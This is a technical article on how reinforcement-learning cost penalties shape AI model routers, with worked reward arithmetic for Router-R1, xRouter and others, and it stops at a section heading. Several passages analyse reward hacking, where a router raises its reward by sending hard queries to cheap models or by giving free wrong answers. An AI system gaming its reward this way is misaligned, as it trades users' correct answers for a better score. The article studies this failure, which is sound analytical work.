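# Cost penalties in training AI model routers, and whether they trade away answer quality

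## How a router is trained to prefer cheaper models

An AI model router is a program that chooses which of several AI models should answer a query. The models differ in ability and price, and most operators use a router to save money by sending easy queries to a cheap model and reserving an expensive one for queries that need it. Developers train some routers by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. For several of these routers, using an expensive model lowers the score. This penalty saves money, but it may also push the router towards cheap models on queries they cannot answer.

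### Why services choose among models

One provider's models can differ in price by a factor of a hundred. OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, gives rates per million tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). On the half-price Flex tier, GPT-6 Astra costs $5 for input and $25 for output, while GPT-6 Luna costs $0.05 and $0.25. OpenAI sells the two for different work. Its *GPT-6 Astra* presents the large model as a tool for the hardest tasks, and its *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes an earlier Luna as a model for cost-sensitive, high-volume work.

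A stronger model does much better on some tasks and only slightly better on others. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares Fable, the company's top generally available model for technical work, with Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends as the starting point for most everyday work. On OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, Fable scored 89.3% and Opus 87.2%. On the Remote Labor Index, a test of knowledge work, Fable scored 41.3% and Opus 21.3%. A service that could tell these two kinds of task apart would need the stronger model only for the knowledge work.

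Businesses now pay for help with this choice. Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, reported that the payments company Stripe had agreed to buy OpenRouter, a platform with about 400 models and 8 million users, for more than $8 billion. OpenRouter's customers can rate how much they care about cost relative to quality on a scale from 0 to 10. 潘, in the Chinese news article *当AI账单失控，模型路由器成为企业降本新宠*, reported that OpenRouter's automatic router picks Google's inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite about a third of the time and the more powerful GPT-5.5 about a tenth of the time.

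### The router and its model pool

A router's model pool is the set of models it can call. *Router-R1* (Zhang, Feng and You, 2025) used a pool of six open models, ranging from about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to well over 100 billion. *xRouter* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Salesforce project, used twelve models, including GPT-5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5-Pro.

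The simplest routers make a single call, picking one model for each query and passing on its answer. A multi-call router works in steps. Router-R1, a small language model with 3 billion parameters, writes out some reasoning, picks a model from the pool, sends it a sub-question and reads the reply. It can do this up to four times before it gives a final answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that it made more calls on questions that require combining several facts. The router in xRouter, a model with 7 billion parameters, can also answer without calling another model.

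When a router can make several calls per task, a cheap call that returns a poor reply may lead to more calls, and the total can exceed the price of one good call at the start. Qian and colleagues therefore track cost over the whole task as well as at each decision. Extra calls also take time, so the survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) recommends multi-call routers mainly where the savings outweigh the delay.

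### Reinforcement learning in outline

A router's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action for a given query. Before training, a router might call the small and large models 50% of the time each, whatever the query. During training, it acts on thousands of queries, and a formula turns each attempt into a single number, the reward. The training program then makes a small adjustment to the policy, called an update.

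The direction of an update depends on the advantage, which is how much better an action scored than a baseline. Suppose a router attempts one query four times, and three attempts receive a reward of 1 and the fourth receives 0. If the baseline is the average reward, 0.75, each successful attempt has an advantage of +0.25 and the failure has −0.75. The update makes the choices behind the successes more likely and the choices behind the failure less likely, in proportion to those numbers.

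Routers are often trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). PPO limits how far one update can move the policy, and usually takes its baseline from a second network that predicts the reward. GRPO omits the second network and compares several attempts at the same query, as in the example above. Zhang and colleagues trained Router-R1 with PPO, and Qian and colleagues used DAPO, a relative of GRPO.

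### One number for quality and cost

The outcome reward scores whether the final answer is right, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The cost penalty grows with the money or computation that the called models use. Training needs one number, so the designer has to combine the two, and the plainest way is subtraction:

reward = outcome − (cost weight × cost)

The cost weight sets how much the penalty counts. In an invented pool of two models, a call to the large model costs 1 unit and a call to the small model costs 0.05. With a cost weight of 0.5, a right answer earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 from the large model and 0.975 from the small one. If a router answers a query correctly four times, twice with each model, the average reward is about 0.74, so the small-model attempts get an advantage of about +0.24 and the large-model attempts about −0.24. Although all four answers were right, the update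 shifts the policy towards the small model, which is what the designer wanted.

On other queries the same arithmetic favours the large model. On average a call to it earns more whenever

gain in the chance of a right answer > cost weight × extra cost

Here the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.95, or 0.475. On an easy query, the small model might be right 95% of the time and the large one 97%. The gain of 0.02 is below 0.475, so the router picks the small model. On a hard query, the figures might be 10% and 90%. The gain of 0.8 is above 0.475, so the router picks the large model. If the cost weight is zero, price has no influence, and raising the weight increases the gain in accuracy needed to justify an expensive call.

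Published formulas do not simply subtract cost from the outcome reward. In Router-R1, increasing a weight called alpha shrinks the outcome reward and enlarges the cost term. xRouter uses a weight called lambda and gives no reward for a wrong answer, however cheap.

Any such reward is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that training maximises in place of what the designer wants, which is good answers at a sensible price. Zhang and colleagues measure good answers by exact match, which gives credit only if the answer equals a reference answer, so a correct answer in other words gets none. They measure price by the length of the called model's output and a rate that depends on the model's size, so the router's own reasoning is not counted. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward through behaviour that the designer did not want. Zhang and colleagues guard against one form of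 it by giving no credit for correctness or cheapness to an output in the wrong format. To set the cost weight, the designer must also guess in advance how much accuracy a given saving is worth.

### Three possible results

A router that costs less but makes more mistakes than its operator's best model may be a success or a failure. Suppose a service has a small model that answers 45% of its queries correctly at $0.50 per thousand queries, and a large model that answers 80% correctly at $10. The table shows three hypothetical routers that choose between these models, and the average reward each would earn if a cost of 1 represents $10 per thousand queries.

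| Router | Cost per 1,000 queries | Accuracy | Reward at cost weight 0.5 | Reward at cost weight 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4.00 | 76% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| B | $6.00 | 60% | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| C | $0.50 | 45% | 0.43 | 0.38 |

Router A is four points less accurate than the large model but costs 60% less. If the operator accepts that exchange and no available alternative is both cheaper and more accurate, the lost accuracy is an intended trade-off.

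Router B is dominated, meaning that some available alternative beats it on quality or cost without losing on the other. Router A is both cheaper and more accurate. Even randomly sending 58% of queries to the large model and the rest to the small one would do better than B, since it would also cost about $6 and would get 65% right. A high cost weight cannot explain B, because A earns more reward than B at every weight in the formula. If the same router could have learned A's behaviour, the fault lies in the training, the data or the router's ability to judge queries.

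Router C sends every query to the small model and gets more than half of the answers wrong. With a cost weight of 0.5, its reward is lower than A's. With a weight of 1.5, its reward is the highest of the three. At that weight, the penalty for calling the large model is about 1.43 higher than for calling the small one, while a right answer adds only 1, so calling the large model lowers the reward even when only the large model would answer correctly. Training can therefore maximize the reward and still produce a router that fails a service meant to answer hard questions.

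The chart alone is not enough to distinguish A from C, because nothing on it beats C on both cost and accuracy, and an operator with very little money might choose C on purpose. Distinguishing them also requires knowing what the operator needed and what happens to individual queries, especially hard ones that another model in the pool would have answered at a price the operator was willing to pay.

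Real figures raise the same difficulty. The internet company Cloudflare has released a router that uses a classifier to score each request for properties such as complexity and stakes, then picks a model based on those scores. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026) reports that on Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a third of the cost. That resembles router A, but the result would be dominated if a single mid-priced model reached the same score for less, and a comparison with Opus alone cannot rule this out.

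### Where the idea came from

FrugalGPT, which Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou introduced in 2023, is mainly a cascade, which tries models one after another until an answer seems good enough. As Moslem and Kelleher describe it, the system learns one fixed list of models for all queries. A small scoring model rates each reply, and the user gets the first one whose rating clears a threshold. The first well-known systems for choosing cheaper models, including FrugalGPT, did not use a reward with a cost penalty.

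RouteLLM (2024) chooses between a strong model and a weak one before either answers. Its developers trained it on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models, and on further comparisons judged by a language model. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer. The operator decides how high that probability must be to justify the strong model's price, and can change this threshold without retraining the router.

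Reinforcement learning moved the decision about cost into training. *PickLLM* (Sikeridis, Ramdass and Pareek, 2024) trained a router using a reward with separate weights for accuracy, cost and delay. With most of the weight on cost, one version cost 60% less over a session of 500 queries than the most expensive model would have. However, PickLLM settles on a single model for the rest of a session, so it never learns to tell easy queries from hard ones. Router-R1 and xRouter, both from 2025, choose a model for each query. Changing the cost weight in these routers requires retraining, so for xRouter, Qian and colleagues trained three routers to compare different values of the weight, lambda.

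### The question and the evidence

A cost penalty can produce an intended trade-off, a dominated result, or a policy that earns reward while failing at the task, and several kinds of evidence help show which has occurred. Researchers can work out from the reward formula, before any training, which behaviour would earn the most. Experiments that vary only the cost weight show how accuracy and spending change in practice; Zhang and colleagues, for instance, saw accuracy decline gradually as they raised alpha. Training records show whether a router reached its final behaviour steadily or collapsed into calling one model for everything. Comparisons with routers that learn by other methods help separate the penalty's effects from weaknesses that any router might have, and tests on unfamiliar queries show whether savings on a benchmark carry over to a working service.

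## What the reward formulas favour before any training

Most published routers use one of four reward forms: a weighted sum of correctness and low cost, a reward that counts low cost only when the answer is right, a ratio, or a limit on spending or errors. To see how they differ, suppose that, for one kind of query, a cheap model is right 60% of the time at a cost of 0.1 per call, and an expensive model is right 90% of the time at a cost of 0.6. The reward for low cost is 1 minus the cost, which gives 0.9 for the cheap model and 0.4 for the expensive one.

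### Adding a reward for cheapness

Zhang and colleagues train Router-R1 with an additive reward:

reward = format + (1 − alpha) × outcome + alpha × cost reward

The format term is 0 for a well-formed output and −1 for a malformed one. A well-formed wrong answer loses only the outcome term and keeps its cost reward. In the example, the average rewards are

cheap model: (1 − alpha) × 0.6 + alpha × 0.9 = 0.6 + 0.3 × alpha

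expensive model: (1 − alpha) × 0.9 + alpha × 0.4 = 0.9 − 0.5 × alpha

The expensive and cheap models earn the same reward when alpha is 0.375. Below that value the expensive model earns more, and above it the cheap model does. The table adds a third option, in which the router calls no model and always answers wrongly.

| Choice | Right answers | Cost | Reward at alpha 0.2 | Reward at alpha 0.5 | Reward at alpha 0.7 | Reward at alpha 0.9 |
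|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model | 60% | 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Expensive model | 90% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| No call, always wrong | 0% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The last row assumes that making no call earns the full cost reward of 1, since Router-R1 can answer from its own knowledge at no measured cost. At an alpha of 0.7, a wrong answer without a call earns 0.70, while the expensive model, which is right nine times out of ten, earns 0.55. The cheap model still earns more than either, but once alpha passes about 0.86, the free wrong answer earns the most. A real router would sometimes guess correctly, which lowers that threshold. At an alpha of 0.7, guessing would earn more than calling the cheap model if 37% of the router's guesses were right.

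The cost penalty also grows faster than alpha. Dividing the formula by (1 − alpha) turns it into plain subtraction with a cost weight of alpha ÷ (1 − alpha). An alpha of 0.5 gives a cost weight of 1, 0.7 gives about 2.3, and 0.9 gives 9, so raising alpha from 0.7 to 0.9 nearly quadruples the penalty. To test the cost reward, Zhang and colleagues compared alphas of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 with an alpha of zero. All four nonzero alphas would favour the cheap model in this example.

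Other additive rewards have milder cost penalties. *OrcaRouter* (2026) describes a router for live services with default weights of 1.0 for quality, 0.4 for cost and 0.3 for delay. Leaving delay aside, the cheap model in the example would score 0.56 and the expensive one 0.66. The expensive model would still score higher unless it was slower by more than a third of the delay scale. OrcaRouter measures each call's cost as a share of a fixed budget, capped at 1, so a call at twice the budget gets the same penalty as one exactly on it.

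### Paying for cheapness only when the answer is right

Qian and colleagues avoid paying for wrong answers in xRouter by multiplying where Router-R1 adds:

reward = success × (K − lambda × cost)

Success is 1 or 0 and multiplies the rest of the reward, so a wrong answer earns nothing, even if it is free. K is a fixed bonus for a right answer. With K = 1, the cheap model earns 0.6 × (1 − 0.1 × lambda) on average and the expensive model earns 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × lambda). These are equal when lambda, the cost weight, is 0.625. Above that value the reward still favours the cheap model, although its accuracy is 30 points lower.

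A very high lambda cancels the gate's effect. When lambda exceeds 1.67, K − lambda × cost is negative for the expensive model, so a right answer from it gets a lower reward than a wrong answer from any model. If the designer caps costs at 1, as Qian and colleagues do in some settings, setting K above lambda prevents this.

Another weakness of the gated reward is that, unlike the additive one, it scores cheap and expensive failures alike. If no model in the pool can answer a query, the router should fail cheaply, and the additive reward favours this at any alpha above zero. Under the gated reward, every attempt at such a query earns 0, so no attempt has an advantage over the others and the router learns nothing about saving money on these queries. It therefore learns to economise only from successful attempts, which contradicts Qian and colleagues' argument that failed attempts encourage efficiency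 because they cost money and earn nothing.

The gated reward can even favour a model that costs more than another and is no more accurate. For example, a third model might be right 60% of the time and cost 0.05 when it succeeds but 0.9 when it fails, because it reasons at length on problems it cannot solve. Its average cost would be 0.39, almost four times that of the cheap model, for the same accuracy. With K and lambda both at 1, it would earn 0.57 and the cheap model would earn 0.54, because the reward leaves out the cost of failures.

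Several 2026 systems vary the gate. *Measured Joules, Learned Routes* (2026), which trains a router to save electricity, ranks the candidate models by energy use on each query and penalises a correct answer according to the model's rank. This keeps the penalty within bounds, but the penalty for ranking one place lower is the same whether the model uses slightly more energy or ten times more. The paper acknowledges that failures receive equal reward however much energy they use. *ReCal* (2026) gives side rewards, including one for using other models efficiently, only if the answer's correctness score passes a threshold.

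*Route-and-Generate* (2026) trains a router that chooses how much reasoning to do. It also ranks correct answers by efficiency, but every correct answer earns more than a guaranteed minimum, called rho, and wrong answers earn 0. With the two models in the example, a rho above two-thirds would always favour the expensive one, which would average more than 0.9 × 2/3, or 0.6, while the cheap one could average at most 0.6. A guaranteed minimum therefore limits how much accuracy the router can give up and still earn a higher reward, whatever the prices.

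### Dividing by delay

PickLLM, the router that settles on one model per session, uses a ratio. Sikeridis and colleagues define its reward as

reward = (accuracy weight × accuracy − cost weight × cost) ÷ (latency weight × scaled logarithm of delay)

If both models respond equally fast, only the numerator affects which gets the higher reward, and the cheap model does when the cost weight is more than 0.6 times the accuracy weight. With an accuracy weight of 0.5 and a cost weight of 0.25, the numerator is 0.275 for the cheap model and 0.30 for the expensive one, so the expensive model gets the higher reward. But if the cheap model takes one second and the expensive one takes ten, the numerators are divided by 3 and 4, the base-10 logarithms of those delays in milliseconds. The cheap model then gets the higher reward, 0.092 compared with 0.075.

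The ratio has two odd consequences. First, the latency weight divides every model's reward by the same number, so any positive value produces the same ranking, including the 0.6 that Sikeridis and colleagues used in a test meant to favour fast models. Second, when weighted cost exceeds weighted accuracy, the numerator is negative, and dividing it by a longer delay brings it closer to zero, so a slower reply scores higher. In their test of cost savings, the accuracy weight was 0.2, the cost weight was 0.6, and three of the four models had assigned costs of 0.4 or more. Taken literally, the formula gives those three models a negative reward even for perfect answers.

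### What a failure has to cost

A cost weight is easier to judge as a sum of money. Mahmood (2026), in *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs*, models a provider that pays for each call and also loses money when a user gives up on a task. If the user gives up after one failure, the provider's expected cost is

price of the call + chance of failure × price of a failure

The cheap model is the better choice as long as

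price of a failure ≤ extra cost of the expensive model ÷ its gain in the chance of success

In the example, the extra cost is 0.5 and the gain is 0.3, so the two models break even when a failure costs 1.67 units. If a unit is 10 cents, the cheap call costs 1 cent and the expensive call costs 6 cents, so the expensive model is worth its price if a failure costs more than 16.7 cents.

The additive reward treats a failure as costing (1 − alpha) ÷ alpha units, so each value of alpha implies a price per failure. An alpha of 0.375 gives the break-even price of 16.7 cents. An alpha of 0.7 gives 4.3 cents, less than the price of one expensive call, and an alpha of 0.9 gives 1.1 cents. Few operators would choose these figures for legal or medical questions, but they may be about right for a free trivia service.

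The rule changes if users try again until they succeed. Mahmood shows that the provider should then compare the models by price per success, which is the price of a call divided by its chance of success. The price per success is 1.7 cents for the cheap model and 6.7 cents for the expensive one, so the cheap model is the better choice however much a failure would cost. On harder queries, where the cheap model is right only 10% of the time and the expensive one still 90%, the price per success is 10 cents for the cheap model and 6.7 cents for the expensive one, so the expensive model is the better choice.

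The provider's cheapest choice may not suit the user. Suppose an attempt takes four seconds with the cheap model and five with the expensive one. A user who retries until the answer is right waits an average of 6.7 seconds with the cheap model and 5.6 seconds with the expensive one. The user would prefer the expensive model, but the cheap one saves the provider 5 cents per success. Mahmood prices a failure at the provider's expected loss of future revenue, which may be much smaller than the harm to the user. Under this pricing, a wrong answer that the user never notices costs the provider nothing.

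### Why the choice switches suddenly

A router does not have to send every query of one kind to the same model. It could send a share x to the expensive model and the rest to the cheap one. Its average additive reward would be

0.6 + 0.3 × alpha + x × (0.3 − 0.8 × alpha)

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at one end. The bracket is slightly positive when alpha is 0.37, so the best share is 100%, but it is slightly negative when alpha is 0.38, so the best share drops to 0%. This increase of 0.01 in alpha cuts accuracy from 90% to 60% and cost from 0.6 to 0.1. At exactly 0.375, every share earns the same reward, so the formula favours no particular mixture. The gated reward switches in the same way at its own threshold.

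Real traffic contains many kinds of query, and each has its own alpha threshold for switching to the cheap model. The threshold is about 0.62 for the harder queries above, where the expensive model is 80 points more accurate, and about 0.04 for easy queries, where the two models are right 95% and 97% of the time. Although each kind of query switches all at once, they switch at different values of alpha, so overall accuracy can decline gradually as alpha rises. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why RouteLLM's routers still work with a new pair of models. If ranking queries by how much the stronger model improves accuracy gives the same order for the new pair, the router only needs a different cut-off.

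This depends on the router being able to distinguish easy queries from hard ones. Suppose the traffic is half easy and half hard, with the figures just given, and alpha is 0.5. A router that can distinguish them sends only the hard queries to the expensive model, and gets 92.5% of answers right at an average cost of 0.35. A router that cannot distinguish them has to treat all queries alike. The expensive model gains 41 points on average for an extra cost of 0.5, which is not enough to justify using it at this alpha, so the router sends everything to the cheap model and gets 52.5% right. The reward formula and cost weight are the same in both cases, so a large loss of accuracy can come from a router's failure to identify hard queries as well as from a penalty that is too high.

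### Setting a limit

A designer who wants a mixture of models can set a limit on average cost and maximise accuracy within it. With a limit of 0.35 in the original example, the best router sends half of the queries to each model and gets 75% right. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) proves a general version of this result. For any budget, there is a cost weight at which the best router sends each query to the model with the highest quality minus weighted cost, choosing at random between models that tie. In one of the paper's examples, two models cost 0.9 and 1 and have estimated qualities of 0.8 and 0.9 on general questions. With a cost weight of 1 they tie at −0.1, and the router sends 70% of these questions to the cheaper model. A drawback is that identical queries can go to different models. The result also assumes accurate quality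 estimates. If the estimates are wrong, the router can make bad choices while staying within budget.

The cost weight that meets a budget is usually unknown in advance, so training has to find it. The usual method treats the weight as a multiplier and adjusts it while training the router. If the router overspends, the multiplier rises, which lowers the reward for expensive calls. If the router underspends, the multiplier falls. In the example it settles at 0.6, where the two models receive the same reward. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a method of this kind for a router that decides whether an AI judge should reason at length before comparing two answers. The method maximises the share of correct judgements within a fixed budget, and it measures both accuracy and spending on a worst-case mix of queries in case traffic changes.

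Their reward also includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its choices. With this bonus, the best policy changes gradually with the multiplier instead of switching suddenly. In the example, with an entropy weight of 0.1, the best share for the expensive model is 62% when the multiplier is 0.5, 50% when it is 0.6 and 38% when it is 0.7. A small error in the multiplier therefore changes the mixture only slightly.

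The limit can also apply to quality. *PROTEUS* (2026) describes a router that takes an accuracy target from the operator. During training, a multiplier rises when accuracy is below the target and falls when accuracy is above it. A higher multiplier makes saving money less attractive. In the example, the cheapest way to reach a target of 80% is to send two-thirds of queries to the expensive model, at an average cost of 0.43. Operators may find it easier to choose an accuracy target than a cost weight. However, these two models could not reach a target of 95%, so the multiplier would keep rising.

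A limit on average quality loss does not protect each query. *Quality-Constrained Routing over a Fixed Pool of Quantized Mixture-of-Experts Instances* (2026) sets a tolerance for lost quality in each class of requests, and notes that assignments that lose less than the tolerance can offset others in the same class that lose more. A class could meet an 80% accuracy target even if half of its users got right answers 100% of the time and the other half only 60% of the time. If failures on some requests are much more serious than on others, the operator has to put those requests in a separate class.

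### Is the cost penalty a faulty proxy?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal test for whether a proxy is safe to maximise. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if they rank some two policies in opposite orders. Its example is a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the latter. No such reversal exists if the reward counts both the attic and the bedroom.

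Most proxies fail this test. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a useful proxy passes only when it ranks every policy exactly as the true objective does. They also show that exceptions exist when the set of possible policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this second result by showing that there are no exceptions when all the policies lie on a single line.

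A router choosing between two models for one kind of query is such a case, since its policies differ only in the share x. The proxy and the true objective each either rise or fall with x, so the proxy ranks the policies either all correctly or all backwards. Suppose an operator's true cost weight is 0.3, which values avoiding a failure at about 33 cents. An alpha of 0.35 gives a weight of 0.54, which is nearly twice the true weight but still ranks every policy correctly. An alpha of 0.4 gives a weight of 0.67 and reverses the ranking.

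A proxy that fails the test may still do little harm. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and suggest counting only reversals that lose more than a certain amount of true reward. If the operator's true weight were 0.59 and the proxy's 0.61, the proxy would reverse the ranking and accuracy would fall by 30 points, but the operator would lose only 0.005 units of value per query, because the savings would almost make up for the mistakes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a different test, under which hacking occurs if the trained policy earns less true reward than some base policy. If the base policy splits queries evenly and the trained router always picks the cheap model, the result counts as hacking at a true weight of 0.3, where the trained router earns 0.57 against 0.645 for the even split, but not at 0.9, where it earns 0.51 against 0.435.

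The same router can thus be a failure for one operator and a success for another. Cost penalties can be defended on this basis, since a router that accepts more mistakes to save money is doing what the operator asked if the operator chose the weight. The additive form gives this defence some mathematical support, because a dominated policy never earns the highest reward at any alpha between 0 and 1. The gated form lacks this guarantee, as the model with expensive failures showed.

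Critics can reply that a blended score hides the difference between cheap wrong answers and expensive correct ones. At an alpha of 0.7, a wrong answer from the cheap model earns 0.63, while a right answer from the expensive model earns 0.58. A router that moves from the expensive model to the cheap one during training raises its average reward from 0.55 to 0.81 while its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, so the reward curve looks like steady improvement. A single weight also penalises every failure equally, whether the query is about a film or a drug dose. Recording accuracy and cost separately would expose the fall in accuracy, but changing what the router learns requires a minimum quality level or different weights for different queries. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to maximising a single reward.

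The defence is convincing when an operator knows roughly what a failure costs and derives the weight from that figure. It is weaker for Router-R1, which scales each cost against recent costs, so a given alpha does not correspond to a fixed sum of money. Picking an alpha of 0.7 from a list does not really amount to estimating the cost of a wrong answer at 4.3 cents.

### Taking the preference as an input

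Some routers let the operator choose the weight after training. *LLM Bandit* (Li, 2025) trains a router that receives two numbers with each query, for the importance of quality and of cost. These numbers vary at random during training, so the router learns to act under many preferences. The network that predicts rewards keeps separate estimates for quality and cost, and the program combines them only when it updates the policy. An operator could then give quality a high weight for medical questions and a low one for small talk without retraining, which answers part of the criticism of a single weight.

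*SeqRoute* (2026) reaches a similar result more simply. Its router learns to estimate the quality each choice will lead to over a session with a fixed budget. When it chooses, it subtracts from that estimate the cost multiplied by a weight the operator sets.

Both methods still maximise a weighted sum for each preference, so they still switch suddenly between models, and some models may never be chosen at any weight. For example, if the original pool also included a model that is right 70% of the time at a cost of 0.4, it would be more accurate than the cheap model and cheaper than the expensive one, but no cost weight would make it the best choice. This does no harm if queries can be assigned at random, because sending 60% of them to the expensive model and the rest to the cheap one also costs 0.4 and gets 78% right. But an operator who must treat identical queries identically would want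 the middle model.

The same preference can also represent a different trade-off when the pool changes. Li divides each model's quality and cost by the highest values in the pool, so that a given preference represents a similar trade-off in different pools. In the original example, an operator who weights cost at 0.6 relative to quality gets the cheap model, which scores 0.57 against 0.40 for the expensive one. Adding a model that is as accurate as the expensive one but costs twice as much halves the scaled cost of the other two, even though nobody would use the new model. The operator now gets the expensive model, which scores 0.70 against 0.62 for the cheap one, although neither its price nor the operator's preference has changed.

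## What sliding-window percentile scaling does to the cost penalty

In Router-R1, Zhang and colleagues convert the cost of each call to a number between 0 and 1 before it enters the reward, by comparing it with the last 1,000 costs. This method is called sliding-window percentile normalisation. Those recent costs change as the router's behaviour changes, so a unit of scaled cost does not always stand for the same amount of money, and the cost weight, alpha, does not imply a fixed price for a wrong answer. The accuracy that the reward gives up for a given saving can therefore drift during training, even though alpha stays the same.

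### From a price to a number between 0 and 1

The procedure starts with the raw cost of a call, which is the called model's price per token multiplied by the number of tokens it wrote. Zhang and colleagues based the prices on those of Together, a company that hosts open models. Raw costs vary widely. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine, the average raw cost was 150.6 for a router trained without a cost penalty and 5.5 for one trained at an alpha of 0.9. If the reward subtracted numbers of this size, cost would far outweigh the single point for a right answer.

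The second step takes the square root, which brings large and small costs closer together. If one call costs 100 times as much as another, its square root is only 10 times as large. The program then looks up two values in its buffer of recent costs: the 5th percentile, which 5% of the costs fall below, and the 95th, which 95% fall below. It calculates

scaled cost = (square root of cost − 5th percentile) ÷ (95th percentile − 5th percentile)

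cost reward = 1 − scaled cost

With the buffer, the designer doesn't need to know the range of costs in advance, and the percentiles keep outliers from distorting the scale. Suppose the lower and upper percentiles are 2 and 12 in square-root units. Calls at 3 and 10 then get cost rewards of 0.9 and 0.2. Now suppose a model produces one very long answer at 100. If the scale ran from the lowest cost to the highest, the other two calls would get about 0.99 and 0.92, and the difference between them would have little effect on the router. But one such answer in a thousand barely moves the 95th percentile, so with percentile scaling the two calls still get about 0.9 and 0.2.

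The program clips the scaled cost to the range 0 to 1 before subtracting it from 1. This limits how much cost can affect the reward, so at any alpha below 0.5, a right answer gets a higher reward than a wrong one, whatever the two cost. But all four nonzero alphas that Zhang and colleagues tested are above 0.5, so a cheap wrong answer can still get a higher reward than an expensive right one.

When the costs in the buffer are almost identical, dividing by their range would turn trivial differences in answer length into large differences in reward. The program therefore gives every call a neutral cost reward of 0.5 when the range falls below a small threshold.

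### How the exchange rate drifts

Several consequences follow arithmetically from this formula, although Zhang and colleagues did not measure them. Suppose the percentiles start at 2 and 12, then move to 2 and 4 as the router shifts to cheap models. The table shows the cost reward for the same five calls before and after the change.

| Square root of cost | Raw cost | Cost reward, percentiles 2 and 12 | Cost reward, percentiles 2 and 4 |
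|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 | 0 |

The call at 3 earns 0.9 early in training and 0.5 later, for the same work at the same price. A uniform drop across all calls would do little lasting harm, because the advantage measures each reward against a baseline that adjusts. But the gaps between rewards also change, and the calls at 2.5 and 3.5 go from 0.1 apart to 0.5 apart. This puts much more pressure on the router to use fewer tokens on calls that were already cheap, for instance by asking sub-questions that invite shorter replies.

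Moving from the call at 3 to the call at 4 adds 7 units of raw cost. With an alpha of 0.5, the break-even rule for additive rewards makes this worthwhile at first if it raises accuracy by more than 10 points, but after the percentiles shift, it has to raise accuracy by more than 50 points. For this choice, a right answer is therefore worth 70 units of cost at first and 14 later. An operator who had derived alpha from the cost of a failure would have the right value for only part of the training run.

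The scale can change quickly. Router-R1 trains on batches of 64 questions for at most 225 updates. If each question adds one cost to the buffer, new costs replace the whole buffer about every 16 updates, or 14 times in a full run.

Drift can also make the result depend on the router's early habits. Suppose the expensive model costs 10, the cheap one costs 3, the expensive one is 40 points more accurate, and alpha is again 0.5. If a router sends almost everything to the expensive model, its lower and upper percentile costs might be 9 and 12. The expensive call then earns a cost reward of 0.67 and the cheap call earns 1. The gap of 0.33 is smaller than the accuracy gain of 0.40, so the reward favours staying with the expensive model. If a router sends almost everything to the cheap model, its percentile costs might be 2 and 4. The gap is then 0.50, so the reward favours staying with the cheap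 model. Two routers with the same alpha, models and questions could therefore end up 40 points apart in accuracy. With a fixed scale, the same model would earn the higher reward regardless of the router's early habits.

### Where large costs stop counting

Any call above the 95th percentile gets the same penalty. In the table's last column, the calls at 4 and 10 both earn 0, although the second costs more than six times as much. Once a router in this position rules out the cheap models, its penalty is the same whether it chooses a mid-priced model or the most expensive one. If the most expensive model is even one point more accurate, choosing it earns a higher reward.

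The shift to cheap models therefore discourages some expensive calls more and others less. The gap between the calls at 3 and 10 shrinks from 0.7 to 0.5, while the gap between the calls at 3 and 4 grows from 0.1 to 0.5.

Below the 95th percentile, the square root has a similar but milder effect. If the percentiles of the square-rooted cost are 2 and 12, cutting a call's raw cost from 9 to 4 raises the cost reward by 0.1. Cutting another call's cost from 100 to 81 raises it by the same amount, although this saves almost four times as much money.

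The square root and clipping weaken a guarantee of the additive reward. They allow a dominated policy to earn the highest reward, which cannot happen when cost enters the formula in proportion to money. Suppose two models are equally accurate and the percentiles of square-root cost are 2 and 12. The first model always costs 12.25, which earns 0.85. The second costs 9 on 96% of queries but gives very long answers on the other 4%, where it costs 900. Its average cost is about 45, more than three times the first model's, yet its average cost reward is slightly higher, at 0.86. Clipping keeps the reward for the long answers from falling below 0, and because they make up less than 5% of the model's calls, they would not raise the 95th percentile however often the router chose that model.

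The neutral reward of 0.5 could remove the penalty. A router that answers from its own knowledge makes no call, and the program might record this as a cost of zero. If more than 95% of recent attempts made no call, both percentiles would be zero and every attempt would receive 0.5, including one that called the largest model. The penalty would return only after calls became common enough to raise the 95th percentile above zero.

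Whether this can happen in Router-R1 is unclear, because Zhang and colleagues define the cost of one call but not the cost of an attempt with no call or with several. The case of several calls matters because the router can make up to four. With percentiles of 2 and 12, four calls that each cost 9 would earn 0.6 if the program added the raw costs before taking the square root. If it averaged the four cost rewards instead, they would earn 0.9, the same as a single call. Finding out which method the experiments used would require checking the project's code.

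### Why a general price cut makes no difference

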